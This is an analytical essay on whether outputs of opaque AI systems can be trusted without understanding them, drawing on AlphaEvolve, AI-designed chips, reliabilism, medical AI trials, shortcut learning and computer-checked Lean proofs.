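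Google's engineers could find out that the rule worked without reading it. They tried it in a simulator of the data centres, tested it on recent workloads that the search hadn't used, and measured the result again after introducing it everywhere. A bad ranking could also do only limited harm, because the rule ranks machines that the scheduling software has already found able to run the job. But the engineers still preferred the rule to a neural network trained by trial and error, partly because it performed better and partly because they could read it. Google DeepMind lists the advantages of readable code as interpretability, debuggability, predictability and ease of deployment. Readable code makes it easier to notice that something has drifted and to repair it. If one data centre started to strand memory, for example, an engineer could work out by hand what the rule had done with the jobs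 there.

Earlier work on neural schedulers raised the same concern. *Interpretable Modeling of Deep Reinforcement Learning Driven Scheduling* (2024) called the lack of interpretability a key hurdle. It used a neural scheduler to generate examples of decisions and trained a decision tree, a branching series of simple tests, to imitate them. But a readable copy can have the same faults as the original. In an example from *Learning Interpretable Scheduling Algorithms for Data Processing Clusters* (2024), a tree that imitated a neural scheduler called Decima produced the same poor schedule as Decima. After further training on unusual cases, the tree found a better one. This doesn't show that the tree had to be readable to improve, since a neural network could also be trained further on unusual cases.

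### Radio chips that look like QR codes

Radio-frequency chips, which send and receive signals in phones, car radars and satellites, are a harder test because the output itself is hard to explain. Engineers traditionally start from a known type of circuit and adjust it, often for months. Princeton University's *Princeton will lead U.S. effort to design better chips for wireless communication* (2025) describes how Kaushik Sengupta's group instead uses AI to work backwards from the required performance, producing layouts that often "defy intuition but outperform traditional chips". Boing Boing's *AI-designed radio chips look like QR codes and beat human ones* reports that Sengupta compared one amplifier to an arbitrary pattern or a QR code, and that the prototypes beat the best silicon circuits on bandwidth, power and efficiency. TechNews' *普林斯頓大學用 AI 設計射頻晶片，數月流程壓縮至 6 分鐘* (2026) reports that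 the whole design process takes about six minutes.

A counterintuitive chip layout can still have an explanation, but some layouts work for reasons that even their designers can't give. *This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before* (Gruet, 2026) describes a program by Vinay Chenna, a doctoral student at the University of Southern California, that divides a chip into tiny pixels on up to seven layers of metal. The program, which doesn't use neural networks, starts from a simple shape such as a spiral and adds or removes metal at random. It runs a full simulation after each change and keeps the change only if the circuit performs better. Chenna and his supervisor, Hossein Hashemi, who has designed such chips for nearly 30 years, both say they can't explain why the resulting shapes work.

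Chenna and Hashemi have process understanding, since the whole procedure fits into two sentences, but they lack explanatory understanding of its output. The hydrologist who knew why the river would flood, but had never seen the network, was in the opposite position. So engineers might find out exactly how a neural network chose a layout and still not know why the layout works.

The chips work despite the lack of an explanation. Tower Semiconductor made them with its standard processes, and Gruet reports that the amplifiers achieved over 30% power efficiency, meaning that over 30% of the power ends up in the signal, on chips smaller than a grain of rice. Gruet's article is university publicity and gives no figure for a comparable conventional chip, so the claim that a computer designs these circuits better than people do deserves some caution. But an amplifier that meets its requirements is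 useful whether or not anyone can explain its shape.

Designs by neural networks need more correction than enthusiastic accounts suggest. A full simulation of a layout is slow, so engineers often train a second network to predict the simulator's results. *K-TRAIL* (Saha, Newell and colleagues, 2026) explains that such a network tends to interpolate between the layouts in its training data, while the behaviour of a real circuit can change abruptly. In one example, adding a single pixel of metal substantially changed how the circuit passed signals from one port to another. A search that relies on the predictions can therefore settle on a layout that looks excellent but fails in the full simulation. Like the flood alarm with the worn sensor, the predictions do harm when people don't know how often, or where, they are wrong.

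Saha and colleagues propose a remedy that doesn't require anyone to understand the layouts. A network generates several candidates, and the full simulator computes how each would behave. By comparing the candidates, the program estimates which changes in layout tend to accompany which changes in behaviour, then shifts them all towards the target. It repeats this at several stages, simulates the final candidates and picks one that is close enough. Engineers still have to state what the chip must do and which shapes a factory can make, and they have to know that the simulator matches real chips. Studying the layout would help them little, because a single pixel can change how the chip behaves.

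*AlphaEvolve* (2026), an announcement from Google DeepMind, quotes the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, as saying that the system proposed a circuit "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it into its next generation of AI chips. Dean doesn't quite say that nobody understands the circuit. An earlier proposal, which removed unnecessary bits from a circuit for multiplying matrices, had to pass checks that the new version still computed the right function. The same announcement reports that AlphaEvolve improved a neural network that plans the flow of power through an electricity grid, raising the share of problems it could solve from 14% to over 88%. The network still fails on roughly one problem in nine, which would be dangerous if nobody could tell which one. It is useful because a computer can check each plan against the limits of the grid and pass the failures to another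 method.

### Programs that no person reads

The scheduling rule was the last in a long line of programs, most of which no person needed to read. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which uses the system to speed up a form of encryption that lets a computer calculate with data it can't read, describes how the work is divided. A programmer supplies instructions, a first program and an evaluator that scores new ones. The system then puts earlier programs into prompts, and language models propose changes, or mutations, to them. It compiles and scores the results, and adds only correct programs with high scores to its database. The output of one call to a language model thus becomes part of the input to another. Google DeepMind says that a faster method for multiplying matrices took 15 mutations.

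In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), AlphaEvolve mostly evolved programs that search for a mathematical object instead of trying to write down the object itself. A later program can start from the best object an earlier one found. One problem asks how many spheres can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. In 11 dimensions the record was 592, and AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593. No one can picture it, but a computer can check that every sphere touches the central one and that none of the 175,528 pairs of spheres overlap.

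The value formula applies to these exchanges too. A stored program has value for the next step if the language model's proposals score higher with that program in the prompt than without it. The value can be lost in the same two ways. The first is misreading. If one agent reports a river level of 12 feet and another reads it as 12 metres, a floodgate will close when it shouldn't. A shared format has to prevent such mistakes between agents, as understanding the content does for the mayor. The second is that the first agent's reports get worse and nothing detects the errors.

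AlphaEvolve has an evaluator that a person set up to score its output and that runs outside the language models. This makes it an unusually favourable case. When software agents send each other plans, summaries or requests, there may be no final score, and one agent can build on another's mistake without anyone recording it. AlphaEvolve's success shows that output can be useful when it passes only between machines, but it gives little reason to expect the same of agents whose output isn't scored.

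### Whose purposes does it serve?

One could object that all this value comes from people. The 100 in the flood calculation is the town's loss. In an empty valley, the same alarm would be just as accurate but, leaving aside the animals, worth nothing. On this view, the formula has no term for comprehension only because U already depends on a human mind.

*A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction* (Schrills and Franke, 2026) makes a version of this point using control theory. It describes both people and machines as loops that compare the current state with a desired one and act to reduce the difference, as a technician watching an industrial oven and an automatic temperature controller both do. But people can revise their goals, whereas machines have "a given purpose, either by training or design". Schrills and Franke present their model as a framework that still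 needs testing, but they are clearly right that people supplied the purpose of the systems in this section, since Chenna chose what his program should improve and Google's engineers wanted to recover idle capacity.

The objection is correct about purposes, but having a purpose is different from understanding an output. Usefulness requires somebody for whom things can go better or worse, and that person may never see the output. A baby in an incubator, for example, has a great deal at stake in the temperature but understands nothing about the controller that regulates it.

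People often supply more than a purpose. Schrills and Franke imagine an algorithm that uses a patient's health data to predict what resources emergency treatment will take. The staff know that the patient doesn't speak the local language and will need extra help, but this information isn't easily available to the algorithm. Its prediction is more useful when combined with what they know. But the staff could contribute this knowledge about the patient without understanding how the algorithm works.

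The better argument for keeping a person involved is that someone must be able to tell whether the purposes are being served. This doesn't affect a single night's success, but it matters a great deal over a season, because the town with the worn sensor goes on paying 13.6 a day for an alarm it believes is saving money. The counter that disconnects a bad alarm would solve this only while its limit of 40% is right, and the right limit depends on the costs. Suppose the town raises its river wall, so that a flood now costs 50 instead of 100. The alarm is then no longer worth acting on if it sounds on more than 15% of dry days. At 20%, the town would lose money on it, and the counter would not disconnect it. Another program could estimate the new damage, but somebody would still have to decide what counts as damage and how much it matters. That person would have to know what the town stands to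 lose and how to compare that with the alarm's record, but not what any memory cell does.

It is easiest to show that an output is useful when instruments can measure its success, as they can for an amplifier or a data centre. It would be much harder with an AI-written plan for reforming a school, because the results take years and people disagree about what a good result is. Such a plan might be useful even if no one could show that it was.

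Some outputs are useful only if someone understands them. An evacuation map that no resident can follow is useless, even if every street is in the right place. AlphaEvolve has uses of this kind too. In Google DeepMind's 2026 announcement, the mathematician Terence Tao says such tools let mathematicians quickly test a possible inequality for counterexamples, which improves their intuition and makes it easier to find proofs. A mathematician has to look at the results to get that benefit.

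## What can justify relying on a system whose workings nobody understands?

An untested flood alarm may give a town accurate warnings, but the mayor has no reason yet to expect the next warning to be right. *Reliabilism*, a theory of knowledge that the philosopher Alvin Goldman developed in the 1970s, tries to explain what would give her a reason. It holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. People believe what they see without knowing any optics, and reliabilists think these beliefs are justified because eyesight is usually accurate.

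### Reliability instead of transparency

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, applied this idea to computer simulations and called the result *computational reliabilism*. They were answering the sceptical argument that justified belief in a result requires checking every step that led to it, which nobody can do for a large computation, so nobody is justified in believing what simulations show. They reject the first premise and hold that someone who believes a result because a reliable computation produced it is justified, even if she could never check every step.

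Stated that way, the theory doesn't help the mayor much, since her alarm could be reliable without her knowing it. But Schmidt and Blatt (2026) point out in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* that Durán and Formanek also expect people to give reasons for thinking the process is reliable. The reasons can come from four sources. Engineers can compare the system's answers with known solutions and with measurements. They can check whether a result survives changes to the model or is an artefact of one of its assumptions. They can also look at how similar systems have performed, and ask experts. The mayor could collect most of this evidence without anyone examining the network's inner workings.

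Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, extend the theory to medicine and argue that transparency can't provide the same justification. Suppose a network diagnoses skin cancer from photographs, and a second program draws a heat map of the parts of the mole that mattered to the diagnosis. A doctor who finds the map convincing still needs a reason to believe that it represents what the network did. The second program might have ignored an important variable, and if she has to inspect that program too, she has the same problem with it that she had with the network.

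This is a good argument against trusting a heat map only because it looks sensible. Heat maps could still be useful, because a doctor could test one as she would any other instrument, for example by changing the colour of the mole in the image and seeing whether the diagnosis changes as the map implies. By the reliabilists' own standard, an explanation program that passed enough of these tests would justify beliefs about the network. Durán and Jongsma seem undecided about whether transparency is necessary. They present their theory as one that doesn't require it, but later call it necessary, although not sufficient, for establishing that an algorithm is reliable.

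In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) drops that requirement but denies that accuracy is enough. His main example is a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 on about 1,850 identity photographs to distinguish people who had been convicted or were wanted by the police from people with no convictions. Its AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, was 0.954. When Wu and Zhang retrained the network with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, so the original network hadn't simply memorised the photographs. Durán still thinks that its output can't justify believing that someone is a criminal, because what counts as a crime depends on laws and social conditions that the network doesn't take into account. Besides technical performance, he therefore considers how well a system incorporates established scientific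 concepts and theories, and whether it survives testing and debate among people who know the field.

Durán's verdict is right, but it fits awkwardly with his definition of a reliable algorithm as one that produces true outputs most of the time. If the network could pick out convicts among strangers, it would be reliable by that definition, whatever criminologists thought about faces. A better objection is that the test doesn't show that it can. Durán treats the AUC as if it meant the network was right about 95% of the time, but AUC doesn't measure that. Also, about 40% of the test photographs showed offenders. In a population where 1% of people were offenders, roughly five out of six people the network flagged would be innocent, even if it were right about 95% of offenders and 95% of non-offenders.

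Neither version of the theory explains how to weigh the kinds of evidence against each other. Buijsman and Durán acknowledge this, and add that the theory doesn't specify the range of cases in which a model is reliable. That range mattered in a case Durán describes, IBM's Watson for Oncology, a program that recommended cancer treatments. It had been a success in the United States, but only a fraction of its outputs matched the judgement of local doctors in South Korea and Denmark. The disagreement shows why a hospital shouldn't assume that a good record elsewhere applies to its own patients, though it doesn't prove that the program was wrong.

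Schmidt and Blatt find another gap in computational reliabilism. The theory concerns beliefs, and a computer's output becomes a belief only when a person interprets it. They imagine a rescue robot that labels an object in its camera image "door, 100%". A police officer with little training may conclude that the object is certainly a door, while a developer who knows how the program produces such scores will be more careful. So the same output can be part of a reliable process for the developer and an unreliable one for the officer. Since most users can't assess any of this themselves, Schmidt and Blatt think they have to depend on independent certification.

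They also argue that how reliable a process must be depends on what happens when it is wrong. The flood alarm was worth obeying even though half of its warnings were false, because barriers were cheap compared with flood damage. Nobody would accept the same error rate from a program that calculates chemotherapy doses.

Even a correct and well-supported output may not settle what to do. Durán and Jongsma describe an algorithm that detects a raised risk of sepsis, a dangerous infection, in a premature baby. Doctors who all believe the prediction can still disagree about the safest response. Some would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, reply that some of Durán and Jongsma's arguments are compelling but that reasons for fear remain.

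### Medicines that worked before anyone knew why

Defenders of opaque models often point out that medicine has long relied on poorly understood treatments. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew its mechanism. They have given lithium to stabilise mood for more than half a century, and why it works is still uncertain. Doctors were justified in prescribing these drugs because they had evidence that patients got better.

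Plausible explanations have badly misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would make cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed that it didn't. Researchers had reason to expect high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to protect people at high risk of lung cancer, but they stopped a trial early because the people who took the supplements got more cancer and died more often. When people know little about the causes at work, a careful trial is better evidence than a plausible mechanism. A hospital that rejected a more accurate diagnostic program only because nobody could explain it would miss diagnoses that the program would have caught.

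This is a strong argument against requiring an explanation in every case, but the comparison with drugs has a weakness. Every lithium tablet contains the same substance, and patients in different cities have similar kidneys. A network's success may depend on the make of the scanner, and developers may replace the network with a new version. So an opaque model may need retesting far more often than a drug. Drug regulators could approve models for particular uses, as they already do with medicines.

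The philosopher Maya Krishnan goes further in *Against Interpretability* (2020). She argues that nobody has clearly defined interpretability, and that people want it for the sake of other things, such as justified decisions or the absence of discrimination. Interpretability may not be the best way to get them. Someone who suspects that a lending model discriminates can compare its decisions for different groups and examine its training data, without knowing how the model combines its inputs. Krishnan also thinks that people confuse an explanation of what caused an output with a reason to believe it. She seems to be right, since following every sum behind a flood warning wouldn't give the mayor any reason to expect a flood.

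### The case for models that people can read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin agrees with Durán and Jongsma that people shouldn't trust a second program to explain an opaque one. Unlike them, she concludes that people should instead use a model they can read, at least when liberty or health is at stake. In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead* (2019), she argues that an explanation can't be completely faithful to the original model, because if it were, it could replace the model. An explanation that agrees with the model in 90% of cases is wrong about the other 10%, and the user doesn't know which cases those are.

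Rudin's best-known example is COMPAS, a proprietary program that American courts have used to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. A short list of rules was about as accurate on data from Florida. It predicted a new arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. A defendant assessed by these rules can see at once if the court has his age wrong, whereas a typing error in the data given to COMPAS could change his score without anyone noticing.

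Durán and Jongsma reply that it is an open question whether insisting on interpretable models would defeat the purpose of having AI. Their argument about heat maps doesn't apply to Rudin's proposal, because her rules make the prediction themselves and need no second program to explain them. Whether readable models sacrifice accuracy depends on the data. Rudin argues that they usually don't for tables of meaningful quantities, such as ages and prior offences. Readable rules are much harder to write for the millions of pixels in a mammogram, although she and others have worked on networks that compare parts of an image with known examples.

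Readable models can mislead people too. One model of hospital readmissions associated a negative cocaine test with a higher chance of the patient returning. That association doesn't tell a doctor what causes patients to return or what to do about it. Someone who mistakes the correlation for a cause might be worse off than if the model had been opaque. Even so, Rudin has shifted the burden of proof. If a readable model performs as well as an opaque one, there is little reason to use the opaque one, and anyone who prefers it should be able to show what it gains.

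### What a clean record proves

Suppose the flood alarm has given the right answer in all of 300 independent tests. If its true error rate were 1%, the chance of this would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, and it would be lower still if the error rate were higher. So at 95% confidence, the upper limit on the error rate is about 1%. In general, the limit after a run of tests without an error is close to 3 divided by the number of tests, so the town would need about 30,000 error-free tests to get it down to 1 in 10,000.

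The tests have to be independent, and 300 hourly forecasts from two wet weeks are not, because they mostly concern the same weather. The engineers also have to choose one model before testing. If they tested 20 models, each with a 1% error rate and independent errors, there would be a 63% chance that at least one got all 300 tests right. Reporting only that model's record would make it look better than it was.

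The bound also applies only to cases like the ones in the tests. Suppose all 300 were floods or dry days in the rainy season, but 20% of the cases the alarm will face involve melting snow. The tests limit the error rate to 1% on the first kind and leave it anywhere up to 100% on the second:

0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 100% = 20.8%

The bound has risen from 1% to about 21% without the alarm making a mistake. The alarm probably wouldn't fail on every snowmelt flood, but the record contains no evidence that it wouldn't. The town could bring the bound back to about 1%, with slightly less confidence, by running another 300 tests on snowmelt. Or, if a hydrologist had good reason to think the network would handle snow as well as rain, her understanding would partly make up for the missing tests.

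Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, argues that such a record can never be enough by itself. Training often produces many models that do equally well on the test data but behave very differently in use. Many real quantities also have *fat-tailed* distributions, in which extreme events are much more common than in a bell curve, so even a large test set will miss many kinds of rare event. Because the models are opaque, scientists can't inspect them to see which will fail. Duede doesn't think the usual reasons for trusting instruments or experts apply either. He concludes that scientists can be justified in relying on these models, but philosophers need a new account of why. Koskinen, in *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, similarly finds that the existing accounts, including Durán and Formanek's, don't fit easily with how trust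 works in science.

Duede is right about test data drawn from the same collection as the training data. But a trial in the place where people will use the system is also a record of past successes, and its cases come from the right population. The calculation shows that the mayor lacks knowledge of how well the alarm works on snow. Either examining the network's workings or testing the alarm through a winter might provide that knowledge.

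Sometimes developers can make sure that few kinds of case remain untested. Buijsman and Durán report such an explanation for the success of AlphaFold 2, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins. Scientists already had an essentially complete library of the shapes that single protein domains take, so new proteins usually resembled something in the training data. However, the program can still predict a fold that a single chain of haemoglobin would never have in nature without the iron-bearing molecule it normally holds.

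### Using a model to find a hypothesis

Scientists can learn from an opaque model without relying on its outputs being true. In *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022), Duede uses an old distinction between the context of discovery, in which scientists come up with an idea, and the context of justification, in which they show that it is true. Opacity is a problem when a network's output is itself the finding, but it needn't be when the output only suggests what to investigate.

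His first case is about knots, which mathematicians describe in both geometric and algebraic terms. Researchers suspected that the two kinds of description were connected but didn't know how. They trained a network to predict an algebraic quantity called the signature, σ, from a knot's geometric properties. It was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, which suggested that there was a connection to find. By measuring how sensitive the network's error was to each input, they traced most of its success to three quantities. The mathematicians combined these into a new one, which they called the slope, and made a conjecture. They then found knots that violated it, revised it, and proved that for some constant c every hyperbolic knot K satisfies

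|2σ(K) − slope(K)| ≤ c · vol(K) · inj(K)⁻³

where vol and inj are two further geometric measures of the knot. The proof doesn't mention the network. If someone found tomorrow that the network had a bug, the theorem would still be true.

In the second case, a network predicted where aftershocks would follow an earthquake, with an AUC of 0.85 against 0.583 for the leading theory. The researchers compared its predictions with known physical quantities and found three, all related to stress in the rock, that accounted for nearly all of the variation in the predictions. Geophysicists hadn't thought these quantities were relevant, but Duede argues that they could now build them into a theory and test it in the ordinary way.

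A later result on the same case supports Rudin more than Duede. In *One neuron versus deep learning in aftershock prediction* (2019), Arnaud Mignan and Marco Broccardo matched the network's score with a formula that had two adjustable numbers; the network had more than 13,000. The network had still been useful as a source of ideas, but nobody needed it to make the predictions.

Duede's distinction doesn't help the mayor, who has to decide tonight whether to put up the barriers. There is no proof that a flood is coming, and she couldn't confirm the forecast independently until the flood had arrived. Decisions of that kind have to rest mainly on the system's track record, and two widely used technologies show how much reliance a track record can justify.

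### Weather forecasts

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which supplies forecasts to national weather services, began running a neural network called AIFS as part of its regular operations in February 2025. AIFS runs alongside an older model that calculates the weather from the equations of physics. ECMWF announced that AIFS beat the physics-based model by up to 20% on many measures, including the tracks of tropical cyclones, and used about a thousandth of the energy to make a forecast.

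Weather forecasting is close to an ideal case for reliabilists. Forecasts anywhere in the world can be checked against the actual weather within days, and forecasters have kept scores for decades. Nobody has to understand AIFS to see that it does well. But AIFS depends on models that people do understand. It learned from a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model, and each forecast starts from an estimate of the current atmosphere that ECMWF produces in a similar way.

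The record also mostly covers ordinary weather. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025), Y. Qiang Sun, Pedram Hassanzadeh and colleagues retrained a different network, FourCastNet, after removing all cyclones of categories 3 to 5 from its training data. The network couldn't extrapolate to category 5 storms and predicted weaker ones instead. When they removed the strong storms from only one ocean basin, the network could still forecast them there, apparently by applying what it had learned from strong storms elsewhere.

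Neural networks have had similar trouble with real record-breaking weather. *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2025) reports that ECMWF's physics-based model forecast record heat, cold and wind better than several neural networks, including GraphCast and Pangu-Weather. The networks tended to forecast hot records as too cool and cold records as too warm, and their errors grew with the margin by which the weather broke the record.

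Days of record-breaking weather are like the snowmelt floods in the earlier calculation, although here the untested cases are far rarer than 20%. They barely affect an average score, yet they are the days when a forecast matters most. Buijsman and Durán discuss the philosopher Kawamleh, who studied the network that failed in a warmer climate. She argues that it failed because it didn't represent the physical processes that cause the weather, and that representing them makes a model more reliable in a way that accuracy on past data can't replace. The results on record-breaking weather support her argument. But the researchers found the failures by choosing harder tests, and a weather service that knows about these failures can keep the physics-based model running for such days, as ECMWF does.

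### Breast screening

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to this procedure or to screening with AI support. In the AI group, a program gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The program also marked suspicious areas on the images with the highest scores.

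| Result | With AI support | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| False positives | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Total readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings. That alone doesn't show that women were better off, since some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm. A better measure is the rate of *interval cancers*, which women discover between one screening and the next. Many of these are tumours that screening missed, and they tend to be more dangerous. The rate was 12% lower in the AI group, according to the trial's 2026 report in *The Lancet*. The uncertainty ranged from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial didn't establish a reduction. It did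 rule out an increase of 20% or more, which was the goal the researchers had set in advance.

This is much better evidence than a score on stored images. The women were ordinary participants in a screening programme who were randomly assigned to one procedure or the other, and the researchers waited to see who developed cancer. As with lithium, the test didn't depend on knowing how the program arrived at a score. MASAI measured the radiologist and the program together, as Schmidt and Blatt think one should, so it doesn't show that the program could read mammograms alone. The trial also used one AI system and one manufacturer's equipment in one country, so a hospital with other scanners or less experienced radiologists would have to do some checking of its own.

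### Shortcuts that the accuracy score missed

A model can do well on a test for a reason that won't hold elsewhere. John Zech and colleagues reported an example in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (2018). They trained a network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). About 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of the NIH images. The network had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two institutions, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana.

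Zech and colleagues showed that a network could tell almost perfectly which hospital an image came from. Someone who knew only the hospital, and guessed pneumonia for every Mount Sinai patient, would have had an AUC of 0.861. Much of the network's score could therefore have come from recognising the hospital. Heat maps helped show how it did this, by highlighting details such as the metal markers that technicians place at the edge of the image. But the drop in Indiana was enough to reveal a problem, and anyone with a third hospital's images could have found that drop without understanding how the network worked.

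Better tests were also enough for the weather networks, but not for Wu and Zhang's face classifier. Their photographs of convicts came from the police and most of the others came from the internet, so the network may have learned to distinguish two kinds of photograph. New photographs from a single source would test that. But no test on photographs could establish that a convicted person is a criminal. To see that problem, one has to know how people come to be convicted, but doesn't need to know how the network works.

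*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), by Rich Caruana and colleagues, describes the hardest case to catch with tests. In the 1990s, researchers trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network was the most accurate. Another model produced readable rules, including one that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. This was true in the data, because hospitals knew that pneumonia was dangerous for people with asthma and often sent them straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved many of them. If a hospital had used the model to send these patients home, they would have lost the treatment that lowered their risk.

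The neural network had learned from the same records, so the researchers assumed it had picked up the same pattern and decided not to use it. Testing it in Indiana wouldn't have helped, because hospitals there would also have given asthmatic patients extra care. One could say the model contained no error, since it correctly predicted who would die under normal treatment. The mistake would have been to use its predictions to decide who should get that treatment.

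Process understanding wasn't strictly necessary here either. A researcher could have entered the same patient twice, with and without asthma, and seen the predicted risk go down, but she would first have had to think of asthma. A doctor who wasn't looking for the problem noticed it by reading the rule, and that is the best argument for Rudin's position in any of these cases. Caruana and colleagues later built a readable model that was as accurate as the opaque methods they compared it with. It also rated chest pain and heart disease as protective, presumably because those patients got faster care too. Each of these patterns would have improved a model's accuracy score on the hospital's own records.

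## What is a proof worth when no mathematician has understood it?

A track record is evidence only about cases like those already tested, whereas a mathematical proof covers every case. Mathematicians used to assume that somebody had read the proof. That changed in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. They listed nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions and showed that every map must contain at least one of them. A computer then spent more than a thousand hours showing that none of these arrangements could appear in the smallest map that needs five colours. There is therefore no smallest such map, which means that no map needs five colours. Nobody has checked the computer's part by hand.

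The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that accepting the computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem meant changing what counts as a proof. Earlier proofs were *surveyable*, meaning a mathematician could read one from beginning to end and check each step herself. Tymoczko imagined Martian mathematicians who trusted a genius called Simon so much that "Simon says" became an acceptable step in a proof. Computers deserve more trust than Simon because we have good evidence that they work, but that evidence comes from experience. If Tymoczko is right, we know the theorem partly as a physicist knows the result of an experiment.

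Paul Teller replied in 1980 that mathematicians survey a proof to find out whether it is correct, but that a proof doesn't have to be surveyable to be a proof. This seems right, and human readers aren't especially reliable checkers. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* recounts that after four years a panel of twelve referees would say only that they were 99% certain it was correct. Hales then led a project, finished in 2014, to write out the whole proof in a form that a computer could check. Georges Gonthier had done the same for the four-colour theorem by 2005.

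These checks removed most of the doubt about correctness, but the mathematician William Thurston thought correctness had never been the main complaint. In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), he wrote that people were unhappy with Appel and Haken's proof because they wanted to understand why the theorem was true. He thought the purpose of mathematics was to advance human understanding, and that proving theorems was one way to do it. Tymoczko asked whether anyone is justified in relying on an unread proof, while Thurston asked about its intellectual worth, and a proof could satisfy either of them without satisfying the other.

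### How Lean checks a proof

Most of the recent disputes involve Lean, a proof assistant that Leonardo de Moura began developing at Microsoft in 2013. A proof assistant checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. In Lean, a statement is a *type*, a precise description of what would count as a proof of it, and a proof is an object of that type, called a *proof term*. For example, a proof of "A and B" is a pair containing a proof of A and a proof of B. A proof of "if A and B, then B and A" is a function that takes such a pair and returns its parts in reverse order. To check this proof, Lean only has to confirm that the function's output has the right type. A proof about every whole number is a function that turns any number n into a proof for n, so a finite file can cover infinitely many cases.

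Hardly anyone writes long proofs in this form. People and AI systems use a more convenient language, and a large program called the elaborator translates it into proof terms. A much smaller program, the *kernel*, then checks the terms. As *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework* (2026) explains, acceptance depends only on the kernel. If the kernel works, a mistake by the elaborator or by the AI system that wrote the proof can't make it accept a false theorem. So mathematicians can rely on an AI system's proof without knowing how often the system is right, which the mayor did need to know about her flood alarm.

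Every proof starts from assumptions. Lean's three standard axioms are, roughly, that two statements that imply each other are equal, that one may treat equivalent objects as equal, and that one may choose an element from any nonempty collection. Someone could cheat by adding an axiom that amounts to the theorem itself. Lean also accepts the word "sorry" in place of a missing proof, so that people can keep working and fill the gap later. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) lists a few other ways to get around a complete proof, including accepting a program's result without having the kernel check the calculation. A simple command prints the axioms that a theorem depends on, which would expose an added axiom or a hidden "sorry".

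The kernel itself could contain a mistake, and Lean's kernel has had bugs. Programmers have therefore written other versions in different languages. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that a bug in one version is unlikely to appear in another.

A kernel cannot detect that a theorem isn't the one people care about. Suppose someone writes a formal proof that every even prime number greater than 2 is a perfect square. Lean will accept it, because there are no such numbers and so no counterexamples. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* warns that a real formalisation can also depend on a condition that nothing satisfies, or can prove something weaker than its author intended. In the Lean Zulip chat archive (2025), Violeta Hernández distinguishes such mistaken statements from proofs that exploit a flaw in the software.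 Checking a proof with more kernels protects against exploits, but somebody still has to read the statement and know what it means. Outside mathematics, it is often much harder to state what one wants.

### Seventeen million lines

Bernhard Riemann's hypothesis of 1859 concerns the zeta function. For numbers s greater than 1, the function is the infinite sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, and mathematicians have a standard way to extend it to other complex numbers. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Riemann proposed that all its other zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2. If he was right, the frequency of prime numbers always stays close to the expected frequency.

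On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced in a four-page note that he and the company's AI model, Claude, had proved the Riemann hypothesis and a generalised version of it. Instead of a paper, he released Lean code, which according to Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) contains 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files.

The note gives some idea of the strategy. Mathematicians proved a version of the hypothesis for *function fields*, where polynomials take the place of whole numbers, long ago. One such proof, by Sergei Stepanov, uses a function that is zero several times over at the same point, as x² is at 0. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of these repeated zeros. In the extracts that thezvi reproduces, Alpöge writes that he steered the work towards a setting that resembled a simpler problem, and that Claude then suggested a substitute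 for the repeated zeros. It was a long chain of *theta lifts*, operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. For a sum over numbers up to X, the chain has √X links, which would be a million for X equal to a trillion.

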